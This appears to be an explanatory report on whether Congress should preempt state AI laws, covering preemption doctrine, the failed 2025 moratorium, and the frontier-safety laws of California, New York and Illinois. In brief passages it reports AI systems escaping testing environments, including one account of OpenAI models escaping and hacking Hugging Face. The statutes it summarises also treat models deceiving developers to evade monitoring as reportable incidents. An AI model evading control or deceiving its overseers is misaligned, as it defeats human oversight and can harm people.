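# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the 120th Congress

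## What preemption means and how the question reached the 120th Congress

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Federal statutes already limit what states may require of drug makers, banks, airlines, car manufacturers and tobacco companies. Congress has passed no comparable general law for AI, though it has legislated on particular uses. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires internet platforms to remove sexually explicit images posted without the subject's consent. Meanwhile, several states have written their own rules for the companies that build and use AI models. Critics call the result a patchwork because requirements differ from state to state. One dispute facing the 120th Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027, is whether federal law should override those state rules, and if so, how many.

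### How federal law displaces state law

The power to preempt state law comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it. The National Constitution Center explains that Congress can bar states from legislating on some subjects entirely, as long as the Constitution authorizes the federal law. Courts decide how much state law a given statute displaces. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the kinds of preemption that the Supreme Court recognizes.

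Express preemption is preemption written into the text of a federal statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enact laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier." The Supreme Court has read those words broadly enough to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares. Congress passed the act mainly to free airlines from regulation, so it also shows that preemption can remove state rules without replacing them with equivalent federal ones.

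Courts infer field preemption, without express wording in the statute, where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that federal immigration law displaced a Pennsylvania statute that required foreigners to register with the state, pay a fee and carry a card. Pennsylvania's law did not contradict the federal registration scheme, but within a preempted field even a state law that supplements the federal one is invalid.

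Courts also infer conflict preemption. It applies when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The Supreme Court has illustrated the first kind of conflict with hypothetical avocado laws. If federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state banned the sale of those with less than 8%, no avocado could legally be sold in that state, and the state law would be preempted. Cases about obstructed purposes are harder because judges have to decide what Congress was trying to achieve. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have urged the Court to abandon that branch of the doctrine, though as of 2023 this was a minority view.

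Even when a statute has an express preemption clause, a court can find that it preempts more by implication, so the clause in an AI bill may not cover all the state law the bill displaces. States also cannot count on the presumption that Congress did not intend to displace their traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute contains an express clause, so much depends on how a bill is drafted.

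### Floors, ceilings, moratoriums and savings clauses

A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves states free to require more. Under the federal law on electronic fund transfers, for example, a state law that gives consumers greater protection stays in force. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for instance, prohibits state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used that clause to set aside California rules for slaughterhouses. The slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules, but as the Congressional Research Service points out, that did not matter under a ceiling because California's rules added to the federal ones.

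In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on state AI laws for a set time, with or without federal rules in their place. If there are no federal rules, there is no federal requirement to serve as a floor or a ceiling for state laws.

A savings clause lists the kinds of state law that a preemption clause leaves alone. Most AI preemption proposals contain one, and supporters tend to point to it when critics worry about a particular state law. Its protection has limits, as a 2000 Supreme Court case about car airbags shows. The federal car safety statute had a preemption clause barring state safety standards that differed from federal ones. It also had a savings clause, under which a manufacturer that met the federal standards could still be liable under common law (the law judges develop through cases, which covers most injury suits). Plaintiffs sued Honda under state law for designing a car without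 a driver's airbag. The Court held, partly because of the savings clause, that the preemption clause did not block the suit. But it blocked the suit anyway because the suit would frustrate a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar suit over rear seat belts, which involved a different federal safety standard, because it judged that giving manufacturers a choice was a minor aim of the regulators in that case.

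So two bills that both "preempt state AI laws" can differ enormously in what they leave standing.

### The moratorium of 2025

The first attempt in Congress was a very broad moratorium. House Republicans put it in section 43201(c) of their 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and it covered both state and local regulation, as Hung (2026) recounts in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. It would have barred states for ten years from enacting or enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, without setting any federal rules in exchange. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, shortly before the House vote the drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, said that states could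 also keep applying general consumer protection laws to AI, as long as those laws did not single it out.

The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), the party's record of that day's floor votes, shows that all 215 votes in favor came from Republicans and that two Republicans joined 212 Democrats against. The vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium itself, because members were voting on a tax and spending package that drew far more attention, and an effort by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the AI provision had already failed in the Rules Committee.

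The provision had to change in the Senate. Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, and the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills any provision whose main concern is not budgetary. A flat ban on state laws appeared to break that rule, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on funding. States would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to remain eligible for additional money from the federal broadband program BEAD, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted that version.

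How much money a state could lose was also disputed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate text would have barred states that regulated AI only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, maintained that it put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk. The dispute never had to be settled because the text did not become law.

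Supporters of the pause argued that a patchwork of state rules was holding back American companies in their competition with China. State legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. The Republican opposition mattered most because the party's margin was so thin that the Senate later passed the whole budget bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. According to Axios (2025), Republican senators objected in particular that their own states had AI laws they valued and that the pause endangered popular internet grants.

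Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the matter. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without permission. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and added a savings clause exempting some state laws, including ones on child safety and performers' voices. Critics said the exemptions were weaker than they looked. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the text would still have affected the enforcement of any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. This condition could have removed much of the protection the savings clause offered.

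Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. She told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. She objected, then, to preempting state laws without federal laws in place, not to preemption itself.

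The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 after four in the morning on July 1, 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The moratorium had more support than the tally suggests, though people still cite the vote as proof that it had none. Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the compromise had failed. Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media had opposed the moratorium, said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. The vote does show that a moratorium without federal protections could not keep enough Republican support, even in a bill the party badly wanted to pass.

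### The defense bill and what followed

Within five months, supporters tried again, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. In November 2025, President Trump said the country needed a single federal standard, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise suggested adding preemption to the defense bill. *State AI Law Preemption Efforts & More* (Clark, 2025) reports that the administration had drafted an executive order against state AI laws but put it on hold while Republicans in Congress considered legislation. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, White House AI adviser David Sacks led a late push for the provision, and major AI developers supported a federal standard.

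Some of the loudest objections again came from the president's own party. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) lists Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Sanders among the opponents. DeSantis said slipping the measure into a defense bill was an insult to voters. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but that supporters were still looking for another. The compromise text of the defense bill left preemption out, as MeriTalk reported, and the Senate approved it on December 17.

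This second defeat is harder to interpret than the first because Congress did not vote on preemption this time and, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted at the time, the provision's contents were never clear. It may have resembled the summer's moratorium or come with federal rules attached. The public record supports only the conclusion that Republican leaders did not think they could include it in the defense bill.

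In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. By March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders were hoping to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). In a legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reported. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte has since introduced the FRONTIER Act,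 with Trahan among its cosponsors. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto their bills.

Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of the second year dies, however far it has advanced. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the 119th Congress ends, a member of the 120th will have to reintroduce it with a new number and a new list of cosponsors, and it will start again in committee. Hearings and committee votes from the old Congress carry no formal weight in the new one. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text or renegotiate it. A discussion draft, which is published for comment before a bill is introduced, has no official status, so the end of a Congress does not formally affect it.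 The executive order and the state laws remain in effect while the legislative work starts over.

### The Broadband Breakfast discussions

Broadband Breakfast, a Washington news organization that covers internet and AI policy, held two public events late in 2026 that set out the dispute for the incoming Congress. One was a November 25 preview with two reporters, which it wrote up in *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The reporters were Rebecca Kern, who writes for The Capitol Forum, a news service sold by subscription, and Lauren Feiner, who covers policy for The Verge, a technology publication. They said the new Congress will face the questions of whether federal AI rules should override those of the states, and whether technology companies or everyone else who gets a utility bill should pay for the power and other infrastructure that AI needs. They spoke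 as journalists introducing panels they were about to moderate, not as advocates.

The conference, "Broadband and AI in the Next Congress," took place on December 1 at the National Press Club in Washington. Kern moderated the preemption panel, which had three speakers, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The conference program, Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband and AI in the Next Congress* (2026), had also listed James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, but Keith's report does not mention him.

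Doug Fiefia is a Republican member of the Utah House of Representatives who has worked at Google and co-chairs a bipartisan national task force of state lawmakers on AI policy. Matt Schruers is president and chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Alan Butler, a lawyer, is executive director and president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which advocates for privacy and civil liberties.

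## The state laws that federal action could displace

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about disasters that the most powerful AI models might cause. Other state laws cover more ordinary uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and software that scores job applicants. California's law on the most powerful models has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes, as do Colorado's law on automated decisions and Connecticut's chatbot rules.

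### The three frontier-safety laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and much of its wording reappears in the other two laws. One is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The other is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

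All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use or host someone else's model or build applications on it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

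The three definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical. The risk must be that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
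- evaded the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide falls outside this definition. So does a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of people.

Large frontier developers have to publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. It explains how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. All three laws let companies set their own risk thresholds and choose their own safeguards, but a company that fails to follow its published framework is in violation.

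Frontier developers must also issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they arrange another schedule.

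| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What developers publish | Framework (large developers only); report with each new model | Same | Same, but the framework only from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
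| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

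These fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the attorney general could not seek these fines if it did neither. The fines are modest even for large developers. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

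New York's original version was much tougher. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, a "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The act also covered some smaller models that a developer had trained to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped both tests, so a heavily funded company with little revenue that could have been a large developer under the original act no longer is one. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

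The compute threshold may become outdated. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them.

### How far the frontier laws differ

Law firms describe the overall result differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork," while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "a common state-level regulatory model." The rules on incidents give some support to both descriptions.

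All three states require developers to report the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

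California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York's deadline is much the same. The shorter deadline can also start sooner, since a developer may have reason to believe an incident has occurred well before it has established what happened.

A company can obey all three laws by reporting everything within 72 hours, so they do not conflict in the way the hypothetical avocado laws do. Their differences mostly create duplicate paperwork. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, name their major owners and pay a share of the cost of running the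 program. Developers must renew their registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

Illinois's audit requirement is a larger difference, since the other two states have nothing like it. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor therefore checks whether the company did what it said it would do, but need not decide whether its plan would prevent a catastrophe.

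Whistleblower protection also varies by state. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's act, but only if the employee's job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers in both states must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. In California, once an employee who sues shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but it lets the state's new office write rules, including additional reporting requirements, so the differences between New York and the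 other states could grow without another vote in the legislature.

All three laws also allow compliance with some federal rules to count as compliance with state requirements. California and New York may each designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that meets it satisfies the state's incident-reporting rule. Illinois accepts federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rules include independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, its own. In each state, a developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. Congress could therefore spare companies some duplicate requirements without preempting any state law.

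### Training data, automated decisions and chatbots

Another California law, AB 2013, covers the data used to train generative AI. According to the official summary of existing law in SB 53, developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites before making a new or substantially modified system available to Californians. The requirement also covers systems released since the start of 2022, for which documentation was due by January 1, 2026. Because AB 2013 covers generative AI in general, it applies to many companies that will never train a frontier model.

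Colorado had a different concern, that software would discriminate when it helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the law never took effect. It covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers and deployers would have had an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes that businesses criticized its broad obligations to manage risks and assess the impact of their systems. On May 14, 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement (Morrison Foerster, 2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports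 that the replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on notices and appeals. Suppose a Denver landlord uses software to score rental applications:

1. The company that developed the software has to tell the landlord what it is for, what kinds of data went into training it, and what its known limitations are.
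2. The landlord has to notify applicants that software will influence the decision. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. If the landlord turns an applicant down, the landlord has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played.
4. The applicant can ask to correct false information, such as an eviction that belongs to somebody else with the same name.
5. The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have the authority to reverse the decision and may not simply default to the software's output.

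If the software disadvantages applicants of one race, the new law leaves them to rely on Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Courts would divide fault between the landlord and the developer according to each one's share in the violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and appeal rules. Until 2030, companies will generally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but the attorney general can skip that step for knowing or repeated violations. The new law is broader than the original in one respect, because it has no exemption for small businesses that deploy these tools, according to Alston & Bird.

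Connecticut also tried to pass a comprehensive law, but the 2025 attempt collapsed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In May 2026 he signed SB 5, which *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, describes as a set of separate, targeted rules. Employers that issue mass-layoff notices must now tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. Generative AI services with more than a million monthly users must embed information in images and other content to show that AI made or altered them. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, but Connecticut does not require the frameworks or incident reports that the three frontier laws require. From October 2027, developers of hiring and promotion software must give employers information about their tools, and employers must tell applicants and workers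 when they use these tools. SB 5 does not require employers to audit the tools for bias.

Part of Connecticut's SB 5 regulates companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over time. A growing number of states have such rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts eight besides Connecticut. Operators will need procedures for detecting and responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. Where users might reasonably mistake a chatbot for a person, it must disclose that it is AI every three hours, or every hour for minors. Before offering a companion to someone they know or have reason to believe is under 18, operators must prevent it from engaging in romantic interactions, encouraging disordered eating, or using manipulative techniques such as encouraging the child to withdraw from family and friends. The law does not define some of its central terms, including "inappropriate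 emotional dependence," so operators will have to guess what they cover until the attorney general or a court clarifies them.

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, is narrower. It prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, including encouraging suicide or crime and discriminating unlawfully against a protected group. Violations depend mainly on intent, and evidence that a tool disadvantages a protected group is not enough by itself to show an intent to discriminate. The Texas act is therefore much easier for an ordinary business to comply with than Colorado's 2024 law would have been. Texas also has a regulatory sandbox, which lets approved companies test AI systems under reduced requirements.

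### Developers, deployers and kinds of harm

Federal drafters have chosen which state laws would survive based on whom the laws bind and what type of harm they address. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. It would leave in place general laws and laws about what happens after deployment, including how companies offer and use AI systems. The failed Senate compromise of June 2025 made exceptions by subject, including one for child safety.

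| Law | Whom it binds | Harm it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Mass casualties or very large damage |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Secrecy about training data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers, and developers of decision tools | Unexplained or mistaken decisions about jobs, homes, credit and services |
| Connecticut SB 5, hiring rules | Employers, and developers of hiring tools | Undisclosed use of software in decisions about workers |
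| Connecticut SB 5, chatbot rules | Operators of companion chatbots | Self-harm, deception and manipulation, especially of minors |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and deployers | Intentional misuse, including unlawful discrimination |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judges that the June draft would most affect the three frontier laws, and that other state laws would be harder to classify as regulating development or deployment. For example, an operator might follow Connecticut's chatbot rules by filtering a chatbot's replies to stop it from flirting with minors, in which case the rule looks like regulation of deployment. If filtering did not work and the developer had to retrain the model, the same rule would start to look like regulation of development. AB 2013 is also hard to classify because it requires documentation of how a developer trained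 a system, but only when the developer offers that system to the public. Even the frontier laws require their transparency reports at deployment.

States also define "developer" differently. Colorado's definition includes a company that sells a tenant-scoring tool, even if the tool runs on another company's model. New York's frontier law would not treat that seller as a developer. A federal bill that preempts state laws on "developers" would need its own definition, which could determine whether part of Colorado's law survives.

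The frontier laws put their main duties on a few very large companies, while Colorado's law applies to landlords, employers and lenders, including small ones. A federal law that displaced only state rules on model development would spare the large companies three sets of filings, but a landlord in Denver would still have to send the notices Colorado requires.

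## The case for one national standard

The White House, many Republicans in Congress, some Democrats, technology trade groups and the largest AI developers all say they want one national standard for AI. They disagree about how strict it should be and whether states should have to stop legislating before Congress writes it. But they give mostly the same reasons why Congress should set the rules.

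### Why supporters want a single set of rules

The argument starts from the fact that a developer trains a model once, at great expense, then sells access to it in every state. Showing an extra notice to users in Connecticut is fairly cheap, but training a separate model for each state would be far too expensive. Businesses that buy AI tools can have a similar problem. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives an example in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). If a firm's California and Texas offices work together and the two states' AI rules conflict, the offices may be unable to share an AI tool without risking liability.

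Supporters add that differing state rules burden small firms most. Working out what a state's law requires takes roughly the same legal work for a company with 200 customers as for one with 200 million, but the larger company can spread the cost over far more customers. Schruers warned on December 1 that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, according to Keith. The argument about small firms applies much better to Colorado's law on automated decisions, which also covers small deployers, than to the frontier laws, which mainly cover very large developers.

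Another objection is that one large state can in effect legislate for the whole country. A developer that can neither build a separate model for California nor afford to leave the state may follow California's rules everywhere. Texans would then live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, raises this concern mainly about California and New York.

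This objection is in tension with the objection to a patchwork of state laws. If every company follows the strictest state's rule, companies face one rule rather than fifty, and they object to how strict it is and who wrote it. Both objections can still be right about different laws. Rules on how a developer trains a model tend to have effects nationwide, while rules on how a landlord uses one mostly affect the landlord's state.

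Supporters also say national security and competition with China are federal matters. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a moderate federal regime would help the United States win the AI race, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues more narrowly in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states should not have to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems.

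Lehane's point is a good reason for the federal government to lead the testing of dangerous capabilities. It is a weaker reason to stop a state from asking a company to publish its safety plan or report an accident, since the state does not need classified information to ask for either. The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow American companies down.

Representative Jay Obernolte relies on most of these points in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the press release for his bill, which promises developers "clear rules of the road" and a uniform standard on catastrophic risk. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, and one of them, Scott Peters of California, also criticized a "fifty-state patchwork." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out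 of its developer's testing environment that week. She wanted to require companies to disclose such incidents, so for her a national standard meant new duties as well as fewer state ones.

Offering federal rules in exchange for preemption is the more traditional approach. Congress has rarely displaced state law without replacing it, according to a Carnegie Endowment history (2025). Some supporters would still preempt first. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and allies including the Abundance Institute asked for temporary preemption while Congress works on a lasting national approach.

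### The White House framework

The White House published its own proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on March 20, 2026. The four-page document makes recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the framework goes beyond the administration's earlier AI documents by asking Congress for particular laws. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls it "thin on details."

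The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it proposes that states should not:

- regulate AI development, because of its effects on interstate commerce and national security
- unduly burden lawful uses of AI
- penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law

States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers and prohibiting fraud. They would also still control zoning and the siting of infrastructure such as data centers, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

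The three frontier laws regulate development, so they would probably be among the first preempted. The effect on other state laws is less clear. Connecticut's chatbot rules protect children, but the state wrote them specifically for AI, so they may not count as general laws. Whether Colorado's notices to rejected tenants are an undue burden would depend on how Congress defined the term or, if it did not, on how a court interpreted it.

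The framework does propose federal action. It recommends parental controls, age checks that protect privacy, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm. It would shield households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers. It would leave AI to the agencies that already regulate industries such as health and finance, instead of creating a new AI regulator.

The White House framework offers much less on catastrophic risk. It wants national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and to plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. The governors' summary of it lists no requirement for developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents or hire an auditor. If Congress enacted only what the framework recommends, developers would lose their main state duties on catastrophic risk and gain few federal ones. The result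 for catastrophic risk would be close to the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, but with no end date.

### Schruers and the problem of conflicting duties

CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Schruers told the December 1 panel that the objective was a harmonized national approach, not really preemption "for its own sake." His main example was age checks. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep, including information they could use to verify age.

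Suppose a chatbot company has to keep children out of its romantic companion service. The obvious method is to ask for a driver's license. If the law forbids keeping a copy, the company can record that the user passed and delete the image, but it will have little to show a regulator who asks for proof. If the law forbids collecting the license at all, the company has to find another method that the regulator will accept.

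A national standard would not necessarily remove this difficulty. A single state can create the same conflict by passing both rules, and Congress would still have to balance checking ages against protecting privacy. The example also comes from child safety, which many preemption proposals leave at least partly to the states. The failed Senate compromise of 2025 exempted child safety laws, and the White House framework would preserve generally applicable ones.

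Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently. Colorado and New York already define "developer" differently, which gives his concern some support. On independent audits, he said lawmakers first needed to decide what an audit would measure, and he suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

While it waits for Congress, CCIA opposes state bills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA testified against Connecticut's SB 5 in March 2026 and asked Governor Lamont to veto it in May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment." Lamont signed the bill.

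### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has substantially changed its approach to state laws. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, and relief from "overly burdensome state laws," as Fortune (2025) reported. By May 2026 federal legislation had stalled, and Lehane was describing a different plan, which he called reverse federalism, in which OpenAI lobbies large states to pass similar laws until those laws amount to a national standard.

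Lehane wants state frontier AI laws to share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He credits California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent audits. He still prefers a federal law and thinks Congress could more easily write one based on rules that large states already share. He would leave youth protection, electricity, environmental policy and AI education to the states.

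OpenAI has had some success. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that it influenced both the California and New York laws, and Gizmodo reports that it ultimately endorsed California's. In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed an approach that included mandatory outside audits. The endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

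OpenAI's support for audits is evidence that reverse federalism is more than a campaign for the weakest possible rules. On September 9, 2026, the company also endorsed four California bills awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, Forkast reports. The bills dealt with independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety, and biological threats. The endorsement came after OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

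Even so, the strategy suits OpenAI. The company has a say in the template, and if every large state copies that template, OpenAI needs only one compliance program. Lehane warns states against adding much to the shared elements, which he calls "policy creep." A state that follows his advice is less free to respond to a problem the template missed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

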